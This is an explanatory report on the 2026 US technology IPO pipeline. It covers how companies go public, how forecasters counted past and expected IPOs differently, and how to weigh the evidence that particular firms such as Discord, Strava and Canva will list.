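# The 2026 technology IPO pipeline beyond SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic

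## How a private technology company reaches the stock market

An initial public offering (IPO) is a company's first sale of shares to the public, after which the shares trade on an exchange such as Nasdaq or the New York Stock Exchange. Until then the company is private, which means that its founders, employees and investors own it and outsiders cannot easily buy shares. Bankers and journalists use "pipeline" to mean the private companies that have filed to list or are credibly reported to be preparing to. In January 2026 the US technology pipeline looked unusually full. SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic took most of the headlines, but the pipeline also included a larger group of software, payments and crypto companies.

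Judging an IPO pipeline takes some knowledge of how companies go public, because a company can drop out at nearly every stage, and for much of the process outsiders cannot see how far it has progressed.

### From the first meeting to the first trade

The company starts by hiring advisers, most importantly its underwriters, the investment banks that market the shares, buy them from the company and resell them to investors. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, advises companies to line up underwriters, lawyers and accountants before starting the process, and to plan where the shares will trade.

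Estimates of how long an IPO takes vary considerably. *IPO Timeline and Key Milestones* (2024), a guide from the law firm Ropes & Gray, gives four to six months from the first organisational meeting to the closing of the IPO. DFIN (2026), a vendor of filing software, allows 12 to 18 months to prepare the company, then four to six months for organisation alone, followed by 12 to 14 weeks for the regulator's review and one to two weeks for marketing. A company that held its first organisational meeting in January 2026 could start trading between May and July on Ropes & Gray's schedule, or between August and November on DFIN's.

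At this point outsiders have only press reports of meetings with bankers. The company will say little, because securities law limits what it may say about an IPO before the SEC clears the filing. According to Debevoise's *SEC Call to Modernize the IPO Process* (2026), the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, called these "gun-jumping" rules a "spider web" in May 2026 and wants considerable reforms. While the rules remain in force, a company's silence is weak evidence of whether it plans to go public. A company that drops its plans at this stage loses the fees and management time it has spent, but it doesn't have to announce the decision.

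Next the lawyers draft a registration statement, usually on Form S-1, or Form F-1 for foreign companies. Most of it consists of the prospectus, the disclosure document for investors. Ropes & Gray estimates that drafting takes six to 12 weeks. The company then files the draft confidentially, so SEC staff review it before the public can read it. SEC staff began accepting confidential drafts from "emerging growth companies" (today, roughly those with revenue under $1.235 billion) in 2012 and from all IPO candidates in 2017, according to Fried Frank (2025). Since March 2025 the first draft may leave out the underwriters' names.

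Outsiders learn of a confidential filing only if the company announces it or somebody leaks it. Under the SEC procedure described in Morrison Foerster's *U.S. SEC Expands Accommodations for Confidential Draft Registration Statements*, the company confirms in a cover letter that it will publish the registration statement and all its drafts at least 15 days before any roadshow, the tour on which managers pitch the shares to investors. A company that abandons its IPO before then can keep its draft private. So nobody outside the SEC can count the IPOs abandoned at this stage, and any tally of withdrawn offerings will be too low.

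SEC staff usually send their first comments after about 30 days and take about two weeks to review each later version. Ropes & Gray describes three to five rounds as typical, so the SEC's reviews take eight to 12 weeks in total, not counting the time the company needs to respond. The SEC's *Updated Investor Bulletin* explains that staff look for disclosure that conflicts with the rules or is materially deficient, and that they do not judge whether the offering is a good investment. The SEC publishes the comment letters at least 20 business days after it clears the filing, which is too late for anyone deciding whether to buy in the IPO.

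The public prospectus gives outsiders their first detailed look at the company. It contains three years of audited accounts (two for an emerging growth company), the risks management considers significant, the planned use of the money, and the names of any existing owners who intend to sell shares. Readers can also compare it with the earlier drafts to see what changed during review.

A company that abandons its IPO after filing publicly can ask the SEC to withdraw the filing, or leave it in place and update it later, but competitors and customers will already have seen its financial figures. The 15-day wait also exposes the company to changes in the market. Orrick's *Making IPOs Great Again* (2026) records a suggestion from SEC advisers to shorten or abolish the wait, so that smaller companies can go public while market conditions are good.

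During the roadshow, the company shows investors a price range, its estimate of what the shares will cost. The underwriters record "indications of interest" in an order book, which lists how many shares each investor wants and at what price. The public can see the range, the number of shares on offer and any change to either, but not the order book, so reports that orders far exceed the shares available depend on what somebody chose to tell a journalist. If demand disappoints, the company can lower the range, offer fewer shares or postpone. Demand also depends on what else is for sale that month. Cambridge Associates' *Do Mega-IPOs From Companies Like SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic* points out that investors have limited room in their portfolios and limited attention. This is the basis of the claim that a very large offering crowds out smaller ones by taking money, attention or bank staff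 they would have had.

According to the SEC's *Going Public*, a company can sell shares only once SEC staff declare its registration statement "effective". The underwriting banks recommend an offer price, which is what investors who receive shares in the offering pay, and the company decides. The banks' fee, the gross spread, is a percentage of the money raised, so they benefit from a high price, but their clients who buy the shares would like a low one. The banks then allocate the shares, most of them to institutions and wealthy clients. Outsiders see the price and, soon afterwards, a final prospectus, but not a list of who received how many shares. The company can still reject the price and call off the offering until it signs the underwriting agreement.

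Trading usually begins the next day. The first-day return is the percentage change from the offer price to that day's closing price. It is noisy because few shares change hands at first, which can push the price of a popular stock up steeply, and because the underwriters may buy shares in the first days to stop a weak stock from falling far below the offer price. Once listed, a company that wants to leave the market needs someone to buy out its public shareholders.

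Founders, employees and early investors typically agree not to sell their shares for a period after the IPO, called a lock-up, which most often lasts 180 days. The prospectus lists how many shares will become available for sale and when. The price may drop when many shares become available at once, so some companies release insiders' shares in stages. Cambridge Associates noted before the SpaceX offering that the timing of some insider sales there would depend partly on how the stock performed. In early December 2026, standard 180-day lock-ups were still in effect at companies that had listed after about 8 June.

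### What a company raises and what it is worth

Press reports often run together two numbers that differ by a factor of ten or more. Take an invented company, Pellbrook, with 90 million shares. It issues 10 million new ones in an IPO at an offer price of $20, so that the buyers end up with 10% of the company. The proceeds are the number of shares sold times the offer price:

10 million × $20 = $200 million

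The valuation covers all the shares, including the 90 million that nobody has sold:

100 million × $20 = $2 billion

Suppose the stock closes its first day at $25. The first-day return is 25% and the valuation rises to $2.5 billion, but the proceeds remain $200 million. The investors who bought shares at $20 have a combined paper gain of $50 million, and Pellbrook's managers may wonder whether they could have charged more.

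The company does not necessarily receive all of the $200 million. If Pellbrook's early investors had sold 4 million of the 10 million shares, they would have received $80 million and Pellbrook $120 million. The cover page of a prospectus gives this split, so a reader can check there whether an IPO funds the business or cashes out its backers.

### Listing without an IPO

A company can also join an exchange by other routes, and a list of "new listings" may include these companies alongside IPOs. The SEC's *What are the differences in an IPO* compares two of these routes with a traditional IPO.

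In a direct listing, existing shareholders sell directly to the public and the company typically raises nothing. No underwriters buy the shares, and there is no allocation or offer price, so there is no first-day return in the usual sense. The company saves on fees but gives up control over who its first public investors are, and it must be well known enough to attract buyers on its own. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2025) counts 3,378 US technology listings since 1980, of which only 13 were direct listings.

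A private company can also go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), or blank-cheque company. A SPAC is a shell with no business that holds its own IPO, then looks for a private company to merge with, generally within two years. The private company receives the shell's cash plus money from a private financing. It can be more certain of how much it will raise than in a traditional IPO, and may go public sooner. But the SPAC's sponsors and the new private investors also take shares, so the existing owners are left with a smaller stake.

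In a secondary listing, a company whose shares already trade on a foreign exchange also lists them on an American one. If it sells no new shares, it raises no money and sets no offer price, and it registers its existing shares on Form 20-F, or Form 40-F for certain Canadian companies. According to Squire Patton Boggs' *Securities and Exchange Commission Expands Nonpublic Review Process for Draft Registration Statements*, that registration takes effect automatically 30 days after the SEC receives the exchange's approval. A foreign company that sells new shares at the same time needs a prospectus and usually underwriters. The process is then much like an IPO, except that the shares already have a market price.

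### Why companies list later, and how much later

People often say that technology companies now wait longer before they list, often citing the same two figures. The Daily Upside's *Crypto Firm BitGo Kicks off Huge Year for IPOs* (January 2026) gave the median age at listing as around 6.9 years a decade ago and 10.7 "today", based on a recent analysis by Morningstar, the investment research firm.

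The figures were older than that. Morningstar published them in February 2024, with data to the end of 2023. Its update, *Unicorns and the Growth of Private Markets* (2026), appeared on 20 January 2026 and gives 6.9 years for 2014 and 11 for today, close to the earlier 6.9 and 10.7. A bigger problem is that the 2024 report uses the same pair of figures for two different measures, the average life span of "unicorns" (private companies worth $1 billion or more) before their owners cash out and the median age of venture-backed companies at IPO. It defines that age as the year of the IPO minus the year of founding. The median of whole numbers is always a whole number or a half, so neither 6.9 nor 10.7 can be a median of ages counted that way. They look more like averages.

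Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, counts age by the same subtraction for US IPOs generally, and the medians tell a different story:

| Year of IPO | All US IPOs in the count | Technology IPOs |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 8 | 8 |
| 1999 | 5 | 4 |
| 2005 | 13 | 9 |
| 2014 | 11 | 11 |
| 2021 | 11 | 12 |
| 2024 | 14 | 13 |
| 2025 | 12 | 12 |

The median technology company now lists about four years older than in 1995 and eight years older than in 1999, when the dot-com boom brought very young companies to market. The median age has hardly changed since 2014. Vanguard's *Are companies really staying private for longer*, which uses a separate dataset for 2003 to 2024, also found no material change in the average age of US companies at IPO. Morningstar's figure covers only venture-backed companies, which may explain part of its difference from these results. But its 2014 figure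 of 6.9 years is still hard to reconcile with Ritter's data for that year, when venture funds had backed 64% of the IPOs and the median age was 11.

Comparing individual companies can exaggerate how much older technology companies now are when they list. In Marketplace's *IPOs are soaring. The AI boom isn't the only reason* (2026), the finance professor Joan Farre-Mensa contrasts Amazon, less than three years old when it listed in 1997, with SpaceX at over 24. But the median technology company that listed in 1997 was eight years old. Farre-Mensa's other point, that companies are much larger when they list, has better support. In Ritter's data, the median technology company had annual sales of $12 million when it listed in 1999 and $92.5 million in 2025, about four times as much after inflation.

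These ages exclude companies that have not yet listed, which are the ones in a pipeline. Data on venture funds come closer to covering them. MSCI's *Private markets holding onto assets for longer* (2026) reports that the average age of investments still on those funds' books rose from around two years in 2000 to almost six in late 2025. The 2000 figure was probably low because the boom had filled the funds with new investments. Still, the rise is compatible with the median age of companies at listing having stayed about level since 2014, since that median leaves out the companies still waiting.

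Companies can wait to go public mainly because hedge funds, pension funds, university endowments and sovereign wealth funds now invest in private companies on a scale that once required a stock exchange. At a sponsored panel written up by The Information in late 2025, Erik Peña of the New York Stock Exchange said that three or four private companies were worth more than $200 billion, and that none had been worth more than $50 billion ten years earlier.

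Employees and early investors can sell their shares without an IPO through a tender offer, an organised purchase of shares from existing holders. Charly Kevers, finance chief of Carta, which keeps share registers for private companies, told the same panel that the discounts sellers accept had shrunk from 30% to nearer 10%, and to between 5% and 8% for AI companies. Carta and the exchange both have a commercial interest here, but the direction fits the rest of the evidence. A discount of 5% removes much of the pressure from staff to list.

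Disclosure requirements are another reason companies stay private. A listed company must publish quarterly and annual accounts, report what it pays its executives and, in most cases, have auditors assess its internal controls. Emerging growth companies have lighter duties for up to five years after listing, but a company that waits to list until its revenue passes $1.235 billion does not qualify. In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending many of these concessions to more companies and for longer, according to Manatt's *SEC Proposes Significant Changes to Advance “Make IPOs Great Again” Agenda* (2026). If the availability of private money is the larger reason companies stay private, the changes would probably not bring many to market.

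An exchange still offers daily trading, a public price and a far wider range of owners. A tender offer happens only when the company arranges one. Venture funds eventually have to return money to their own investors, and few private buyers can buy a fund's entire stake in a very large company.

A company that wants to list also needs investors willing to buy its shares, and their willingness rose and fell between 2021 and 2025. In 2021 interest rates were low and a large number of companies listed. Rates rose sharply in 2022, share prices of young technology companies fell, and the surge in listings ended. Many private companies cut costs to make their cash last, while others, including the payments company Stripe, raised money at a lower valuation than before. The grocery-delivery company Instacart and the marketing-software company Klaviyo listed in the autumn of 2023, but their shares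 did poorly afterwards and, as Morningstar noted, few companies followed. Listings did not recover until 2025. Shanthi M's *America's IPO Engine Roared Back This Year* highlights three companies whose shares moved dramatically in early trading: CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, the digital-currency issuer Circle and the design-software company Figma. The lender Klarna and the ticket seller StubHub listed later in the year. By then investors wanted profits, or something close to them, and many companies that had hoped to list in 2021 or 2022 were still private when 2026 began.

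## What was expected of 2026, and how the forecasts were counted

Around the New Year, the Financial Times article *SpaceX, OpenAI, and Anthropic could all go public in 2026* (Hammond, 2026) reported that all three companies were planning to list, possibly by the end of 2026. Their IPOs would raise more than the roughly 200 US IPOs of 2025 combined, and banks, lawyers and investors were hoping for a windfall.

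The Daily Upside's *SpaceX, OpenAI Dominate Speculation About $3 Trillion IPO Geyser* (2026) cites a New York Times report that described plans at an earlier stage. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken early steps towards a listing, and SpaceX had interviewed banks, according to two people with knowledge of the situation.

Bloomberg's 6 January list of candidates was broader, covering technology, finance and crypto. Bloomberg Law's *Space, AI and Crypto Candidates Lead US IPOs to Watch This Year* (2026) said the coming deals might match or beat the 2021 record, which Bloomberg put at $195.2 billion. Later that month Matt Kennedy, senior strategist at the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital, told The Daily Upside, "We are expecting the biggest year in the IPO market since 2021."

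Kennedy's prediction was much easier to meet than Bloomberg's, though the two sound similar. Renaissance Capital's *US IPO Market 2025 Annual Review* (2025) shows that 2025 was the best year since 2021, with 202 IPOs raising $44.0 billion. Kennedy would therefore have been right with 203 IPOs raising $45 billion, less than a third of the $142.4 billion that companies raised in 2021. Kennedy also said the recovery would be gradual and would probably take years.

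The boldest language came from Goldman Sachs. In *Goldman investment banking co-head Kim Posnett on the year ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a Fortune interview, Posnett foresaw an IPO "mega-cycle" with greater volume than the dot-com or 2021 waves and the largest deals ever. Posnett cited the value of the ten largest private technology companies, which was $3 trillion, against $300 billion for the top ten in 2018. That is a good reason to expect bigger IPOs, though it doesn't show that there would be more of them. Goldman also had business at stake, as it was one of four banks SpaceX had met about its offering, according to a Financial Times report cited by The Daily Upside.

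Some people in the market expected the largest IPOs to make 2026 worse for other companies. Phil Haslett, co-founder of EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, told The Daily Upside that an offering the size of SpaceX's or OpenAI's "replaces 10 or 20" ordinary ones. Fortune (2026) collected predictions from readers of its deals newsletter in early January, including one that IPO momentum would last into early 2026 and then slow.

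### The forecasts with numbers in them

Few of the people quoted in January gave a figure that anyone could check in December. Three organisations did, though one of them, Goldman Sachs, did not publish its forecast until 6 February.

The first forecast came from PitchBook, a venture capital data firm. Its *2026 US Venture Capital Outlook* (Stanford, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) gave two scenarios for IPOs of venture-backed US companies: 68 in favourable conditions and 47 in unfavourable ones. The 47 repeats the report's projected total for 2025. The 68 is the average for the decade excluding 2021, which matches the report's yearly counts: 676 IPOs over the ten other years from 2015 to 2025, or 67.6 a year. PitchBook's favourable scenario was therefore a return to normal, and the report said 2026 would realistically be "not a breakout". *2026 IPO Outlook for US VC* (Zheng and Stanford, 2026)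 kept the 68 in late January, when the 2025 count was known to be 48.

Renaissance Capital's *IPO Outlook* (2025) followed in December with a forecast of 200 to 230 IPOs raising $40 billion to $60 billion. The accounting firm EY published no forecast figure, but its *Global IPO market stabilises in 2025 while 2026 pipeline signals potential AI-led* (2026) refers to a "potential" mega wave of AI listings. Goldman's strategists expected 120 IPOs raising a record $160 billion, according to a note described in Free Malaysia Today's *US IPO proceeds to quadruple to record US$160bil in 2026, says Goldman* (2026).

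| Forecaster | Date | IPOs in 2026 | Proceeds | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, from Stanford and colleagues | 1 December 2025 | 47 or 68, venture-backed only | No figure | The higher number needs lower interest rates and calmer markets |
| Renaissance Capital | 18 December 2025 | 200 to 230 | $40bn to $60bn | Markets stay stable and larger companies return |
| EY | 9 January 2026 | No figure | No figure | Leading AI companies go ahead |
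| Goldman Sachs, from Free Malaysia Today | 6 February 2026 | 120 | $160bn, within about $80bn to almost $200bn | Economic growth, confident chief executives, rising share prices |

Goldman expected about half as many IPOs as Renaissance Capital but roughly three times the proceeds. Most of the difference in proceeds comes from OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Renaissance Capital named all three as potential 2026 listings, but its range was too low to include them. Fergal McAleavey, a partner at EY Ireland, thought each could command "tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars", so even one of them could have filled the range by itself. The forecast makes sense only if Renaissance Capital assumed all three would stay private or gave them too little chance of listing to change the total, and it did not say which. After SpaceX listed, Renaissance Capital's *Fall 2026 US IPO Preview* (2026) raised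 the proceeds forecast to $275 billion and left the number of IPOs at about 200.

Goldman's range was wide because it allowed for the giants. The low end, $80 billion, seems to represent a year without most of them. If so, Goldman still expected the rest of the market to raise about twice what it had in 2025. That is a stronger claim about ordinary technology companies than anything in the Renaissance Capital or PitchBook outlooks, though it was easy to miss behind the headline figure of $160 billion.

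All of these forecasters had little public information about the IPOs they were predicting. In mid-December, Renaissance Capital counted 193 companies with public filings, which together hoped to raise a little over $6 billion. Only nine were aiming for $100 million or more. The other $34 billion to $54 billion of its forecast had to come from companies that had not yet filed publicly. Of the 245 private companies it was watching, about 120 had chosen banks or filed confidentially.

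The firm's forecast for 2025 was fairly accurate. It predicted 155 to 195 IPOs raising $40 billion to $55 billion. The actual number of IPOs was seven above the top of that range, and the amount raised was near the bottom of the predicted range. But the firm conceded that the pickup it had expected "never fully materialized". Stanford and colleagues wrote that optimism across the industry going into 2026 might not differ much from optimism at the start of 2025.

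### Five versions of the same two years

A forecast that IPO proceeds will double or set a record depends on the forecaster's figures for earlier years. The main sources disagree on those figures, especially for 2021.

*2025 US IPO activity fuels confidence for 2026*, by Gerring and Schwartz, gives EY's figures, which are based on data from Dealogic. Goldman's figures for 2021 come from a June podcast by Goldman Sachs (2026). Goldman's figures for 2025 are rough estimates derived from its 2026 forecast of $160 billion in proceeds, four times the 2025 total, and 120 IPOs, nearly double the 2025 number.

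| Count | IPOs, 2021 | Proceeds, 2021 | IPOs, 2025 | Proceeds, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renaissance Capital | 397 | $142.4bn | 202 | $44.0bn |
| EY, from Gerring and Schwartz | 416 | $155.8bn | 216 | $47.4bn |
| Bloomberg, from Bloomberg Law | No figure | $195.2bn | No figure | $47.6bn |
| Goldman Sachs | Over 250 | About $120bn | Just over 60 | About $40bn |
| PitchBook, from Stanford and colleagues and Zheng and Stanford | 197 | No figure | 48 | No figure |

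PitchBook's annual dollar figure measures the value of the companies that listed, not the money they raised. For 2021 it is $516.2 billion, more than two and a half times the proceeds Bloomberg reported for the entire market.

The number of IPOs depends mostly on how a counter treats very small companies. Renaissance Capital includes any company with a market value of at least $50 million, even if its IPO raises only $5 million. Half of the 2025 IPOs in its count raised $15 million or less, and 57% came from foreign companies, most of them tiny. Goldman must be leaving out nearly all of these small IPOs. The counters agree closely on larger deals. Renaissance Capital found 71 IPOs in 2025 that raised $100 million or more, and EY found 70. *IPOs* (2025), a post on the legal site The Corporate Counsel, reports that the accounting firm PwC counted 72 "traditional" IPOs in the first eleven months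 of the year. So counts of 202 and about 60 probably describe the same market with and without its smallest companies.

Including blank-cheque companies, or SPACs, would change the totals much more. In 2021, 613 SPACs raised $144.5 billion, slightly more than all the operating companies in Renaissance Capital's main count. Adding them would roughly double the 2021 proceeds, to $286.9 billion, and bring 2025 to $69.8 billion. Renaissance Capital, EY and Bloomberg all leave SPACs out because a SPAC may have to return the money. Renaissance Capital also leaves out closed-end funds, which sell shares to the public to invest in other securities, and Bloomberg excludes "financial vehicles". Renaissance Capital does count direct listings, but there are too few to affect the totals much.

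Sources also differ on the size of individual deals. The largest IPO of 2025, by the medical-supplies company Medline, raised $6.265 billion according to Renaissance Capital and $7.2 billion according to EY. EY probably includes shares sold under the over-allotment option, which lets underwriters buy up to 15% more shares than the basic offering, while Renaissance Capital does not. Adding 15% to $6.265 billion gives $7.205 billion. If so, this could also explain most of the gap between their totals, which is 9% for 2021 and 8% for 2025.

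Bloomberg's figure for 2021 is harder to explain, because it is 37% above Renaissance Capital's, compared with only 8% for 2025. Even if every underwriter in 2021 had bought the full 15% of extra shares, Renaissance Capital's total would have risen to just under $164 billion, still more than $31 billion short of Bloomberg's. Including all the SPACs would overshoot Bloomberg's figure by far more than that. The published rules don't settle the matter, but Bloomberg may have used a wider definition for 2021 than for 2025. If so, its January comparison exaggerated how far the market had fallen. The Financial Times' *SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs set to test limits of AI boom* puts the 2021 record at $156 billion, in line with EY.

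Goldman's forecast of $160 billion would exceed the 2021 record as counted by Goldman, Renaissance Capital and, narrowly, EY, but would fall $35 billion short of Bloomberg's figure. A dollar record is also easier to set when share prices have risen for years. Advisor Perspectives' *Goldman Strategists See US IPO Volume Surging From 2025 Levels* (2026) puts $160 billion at about 0.2% of the value of the Russell 3000, an index covering nearly all of the US stock market, compared with 0.3% in 2021.

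### What the average deal hides

The average deal size for each year since 2021 is total proceeds divided by the number of IPOs. The median, the size of the middle deal when they are ranked from smallest to largest, comes directly from Renaissance Capital.

| Year | IPOs | Proceeds | Average deal | Median deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 397 | $142.4bn | $359m | $176m |
| 2022 | 71 | $7.7bn | $108m | $20m |
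| 2023 | 108 | $19.4bn | $180m | $14m |
| 2024 | 150 | $29.6bn | $197m | $13m |
| 2025 | 202 | $44.0bn | $218m | $15m |

The average offering recovered steadily after 2022, to about 60% of its 2021 size, but the median fell by more than 90% between 2021 and 2025 and has barely moved since 2023. So the typical 2025 listing was tiny, and a few large offerings pulled the average up. The ten largest raised $17.8 billion, two-fifths of the year's total, while the other 192 averaged about $136 million.

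The midpoint of Renaissance Capital's 2026 forecast is 215 IPOs raising $50 billion, an average of $233 million each, which is only slightly above the 2025 average. Goldman's forecast implies an average of $1.33 billion. An average that high requires a few enormous offerings, however many mid-sized software companies go public.

The totals are even less informative about technology. Of the 202 companies that listed in 2025, 44 were in technology, and only nine of those had venture-capital backing, compared with 58 in 2021 and a ten-year average of 20. These nine are the closest match in the data to pipeline companies such as Databricks and Canva. If there had been twice as many, the year's total would have risen only from 202 to 211.

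### The conditions attached

Nearly every outlook mentioned interest rates. Goldman assumed "friendly monetary policy", PitchBook's higher forecast depended on further cuts, and Gerring and Schwartz thought rates could be a defining factor. Lower rates make investors more willing to pay for profits that are years away, and most of a young technology company's value comes from such profits. By 26 January, Zheng and Stanford were reporting that hopes of further cuts had slipped a little, and they didn't know how markets would react to a new chair of the Federal Reserve.

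A shock can quickly slow listings, as tariffs did in 2025. Eight companies raised $100 million or more in January 2025, but only two did in April, when the US announced new tariffs and share prices fell. The market then recovered, with 13 such IPOs in September, before the government shutdown slowed listings again. Renaissance Capital still listed tariffs and inflation among its worries for 2026. The 2025 pattern suggests that a spring shock delays IPOs by a few months, while an autumn shock may push them into the next year, too late to count towards the current year's forecast.

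Zheng and Stanford had expected policy to become more predictable in the second year of the Trump administration. Instead, they added regime change in Venezuela, possible military involvement with Iran and the dispute over Greenland to the list of risks. Neither the Renaissance Capital outlook nor the PitchBook outlook includes the November midterm elections among its main risks, which is a little odd because the date was known and fell in a season that is often busy for listings.

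Doubts about AI were the most awkward condition, since AI was also the main reason for optimism. Renaissance Capital expected demand for AI companies to bring more of them to market, but in the same outlook it named AI valuations as a source of uncertainty. By the time Goldman published its note, technology shares had fallen as traders questioned whether heavy spending on AI would pay off. Software companies made up about a quarter of the IPO backlog, which Goldman's strategists considered a risk to their forecast. When software shares fall, private software companies can expect a lower price and may well prefer to wait. However, Stanford and colleagues had found that two-thirds of the unicorns that listed in 2025 accepted a valuation below their private peak, so a lower price no longer carried much stigma.

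### What would have counted as a miss

EY called its mega wave only "potential", and Bloomberg predicted only that deals "could" rival the record, so no result would contradict either forecast. One weak year would not refute Posnett's mega-cycle either, because it has no end date.

Renaissance Capital's forecast is wrong if fewer than 200 companies list or if proceeds fall outside $40 billion to $60 billion. Proceeds far above $60 billion would be good for the market but still a forecasting error, and a large one if the money came from companies the firm had named in its own outlook. Kennedy's looser claim is correct only if there are more than 202 IPOs and they raise more than $44.0 billion. If one giant offering lifted proceeds above that level while the number of IPOs fell slightly below 202, the claim would be right about proceeds but wrong about the number of deals.

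Goldman's forecast of 120 IPOs will have been too high if Goldman's own count is clearly lower. Almost any year would appear to beat that forecast by Renaissance Capital's count, which reached 150 even in 2024, a quiet year. Proceeds below $80 billion would also be a clear miss for Goldman. Fewer than 47 venture-backed IPOs would be worse than PitchBook's unfavourable case, while a total close to 68 would be the return to normal it hoped for.

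None of these tests separates SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic from the other companies. A fairer test would exclude those three from the 2026 figures and compare the rest with 2025, using Renaissance Capital's rules for both years. To show an improvement, proceeds should exceed $44.0 billion, more than 71 companies should raise at least $100 million, and the number of venture-backed technology companies should be well above nine. Fifteen would be a real improvement on 2025 but still below the ten-year average.

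## Telling likely candidates from rumoured ones

The lists of IPO candidates that circulated in January 2026 mixed companies that had published a prospectus with companies that someone merely thought should go public. A reader can tell them apart by checking what each company had done. The usual evidence, from strongest to weakest, is a public prospectus, a confidential filing that the company has confirmed, a report that it has hired banks, a statement by an executive, and an outsider's guess.

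This order ranks companies by how much they have spent and disclosed. That isn't quite the same as how likely they are to list in a given year, because a company can finish nearly all the preparation and then decide to wait.

### Grading the evidence

EDGAR, the SEC's free online database of filings, is the place to start. A company with a Form S-1 or F-1 there has paid for audits and legal drafting and has let competitors and customers read its accounts, but it has not committed to selling any shares. Motive, which makes software for managing trucks and other fleets, filed publicly in December 2025. *Motive pulls its IPO filing after raising $1.3bn from General Catalyst* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company planned to list on the New York Stock Exchange under the ticker MTVE and named four lead banks, but had not set a price range or the number of shares. Companies normally add those details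 shortly before the roadshow, so a company whose prospectus lacks them may be months away from a sale. The date of the latest amendment also matters, because a company has to replace out-of-date accounts in its prospectus before it can sell shares. A company that has stopped filing amendments is probably not preparing for a sale.

When a company confirms a confidential filing, outsiders know it has drafted a prospectus, but it can still quietly drop its plan to go public. The filing can also be years old. Cohesity, a data-security company, filed confidentially in December 2021. Four years later it was still private, and EquityZen, a marketplace for shares in private companies, named it among twelve IPO candidates for 2026.

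A filing known only from unnamed sources is weaker evidence of a coming IPO than one the company has announced. Bloomberg Law's *Chat Platform Discord Is Said to File Confidentially for IPO* (2026), for example, relied on people familiar with the matter, who added that Discord might decide not to go ahead. That caveat applies to every company until it signs an underwriting agreement, so it does little to distinguish Discord from other candidates. The missing details are more useful for judging the report. Malik (2026), in *Discord, A Popular Chat Platform For Gaming And Tech Communities, Confidentially Files*, noted that the timing and size of the offering were unknown. Dataconomy's sources said Discord hoped to debut in March, and Wall Street expected to see its finances in February. The SEC's 15-day rule allows that schedule, but the date was a hope that anonymous people attributed to the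 company, so it deserved less weight than the filing.

Reports that a company is talking to banks can describe different stages of preparing for an IPO. Strava, the fitness-tracking app, reportedly invited banks in September 2025 to pitch for its IPO, which required little more than time in meetings. Lambda, which rents out computing power for AI, had reportedly gone further and hired banks for an IPO in the first half of 2026, and the crypto software company Consensys had hired JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs. Even a company that has chosen its banks can take a long time to file. Bloomberg's sources said in March 2025 that Discord was working with Goldman and JPMorgan, but they didn't report a filing until about ten months later. The same banks also arrange private fundraising and company sales, so a company that hires them may still choose one of those instead of an IPO.

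An executive's statement about going public commits the company to almost nothing, so its value as evidence depends on whether it gives a date and what conditions are attached. Strava's chief executive, Michael Martin, confirmed an "intention to go public at some point", which can't be proven wrong because it sets no deadline. Cohesity's chief executive, Sanjay Poonen, said that 2026 would be the year if the business kept doing well, a condition he would judge himself. Renaud Laplanche, chief executive of the consumer lender Upgrade, said in an interview that an IPO was 12 to 18 months away. If the interview took place around the time of Upgrade's October 2025 funding round, that meant roughly October 2026 to April 2027. EquityZen still put Upgrade on its 2026 list, although more than half of that period fell in 2027.

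Executives have reasons to talk about an IPO whether or not one is close. Staff who hold shares like to hear that they will be able to sell them, and new investors like to think they are buying just before a listing. Laplanche's description of Upgrade's October round as "likely the last ahead of an IPO" would have appealed to investors in that round.

The weakest evidence is an outsider's opinion, usually expressed in phrases such as "IPO-ready" or "long-anticipated". The Daily Upside wrote that observers had long viewed the design-software company Canva as IPO-ready. That may well be correct, but a company can be ready for years and stay private, so readiness alone is no reason to expect an IPO in 2026. The owners' circumstances are somewhat better evidence. The Information pointed out that private equity firms wanted to offload companies they had held for at least five years, including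 Genesys, which makes call-centre software, and the email-security company Proofpoint. But those firms can also sell a company to another buyer, so their wish to exit is stronger evidence of a sale than of an IPO.

A large private fundraising is a reason to think a company is less likely to list soon, even when its filing is strong. The chipmaker Cerebras withdrew its IPO filing in October 2025, days after announcing a $1.1 billion round, and Motive did much the same in September 2026. Cerebras still went public in 2026, so a company that raises privately should remain on the list of candidates.

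### Who made the January lists

In December 2025, the IPO research firm Renaissance Capital published its list, with companies that had filed publicly on one page and companies from its private watchlist on another, so readers could see straight away which had published a prospectus. The watchlist still needed sorting, since only about half of the companies on it had chosen banks or filed confidentially. The firm gains from public interest in IPOs because it sells research and runs funds that buy newly listed shares, but it does not sell shares in the private companies on its list.

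The Information, a subscription news site, stated a test for inclusion in its list *Nine Tech IPO Contenders to Watch This Year*. At least eight venture-backed US startups had filed prospectuses, begun talking to bankers about a listing, or told their staff they were planning an IPO as early as 2026. This test excludes companies that are merely famous, but it groups together companies at different stages. One that has filed a prospectus is much further along than one that has had a few conversations with bankers. The contenders included Verkada, which makes security cameras, and Crusoe, which builds data centres for AI, but the test alone doesn't show which of the three steps either had taken. Telling staff about a planned IPO is some evidence of intent, because a company that changed its mind would have to explain why, but it is also an easy way to stop people from leaving.

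The Daily Upside, a business newsletter, has no private shares to sell, but the two people it quoted at length work for firms that deal in them. Phil Haslett is at EquityZen, and Evan Schlossman is at SuRo Capital, a publicly traded venture fund. Both firms benefit when investors expect private companies to list. Haslett said that interest in private companies on EquityZen's platform had roughly doubled in a year, and treated this as an early sign of IPO activity. The figure directly measures how many people want to buy private shares. Some of them may have wanted to buy because they had read that a wave of IPOs was coming, in which case their interest is no additional evidence of one.

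The newsletter's list also shows how easily evidence can be overlooked. It mentioned Strava's reported confidential filing in the same paragraph as Canva's reputation for being ready, and called Discord "long-anticipated" without mentioning that Bloomberg had already reported a filing there. A reader would have thought Strava was further along than Discord, although the evidence for the two was about equally good. The newsletter valued its candidates at "well over $3 trillion" in total, but that figure doesn't help in judging the smaller ones. Apart from SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic, the largest companies it gave valuations for were Databricks and Stripe, which were worth at most $250 billion together, or about a twelfth of the total.

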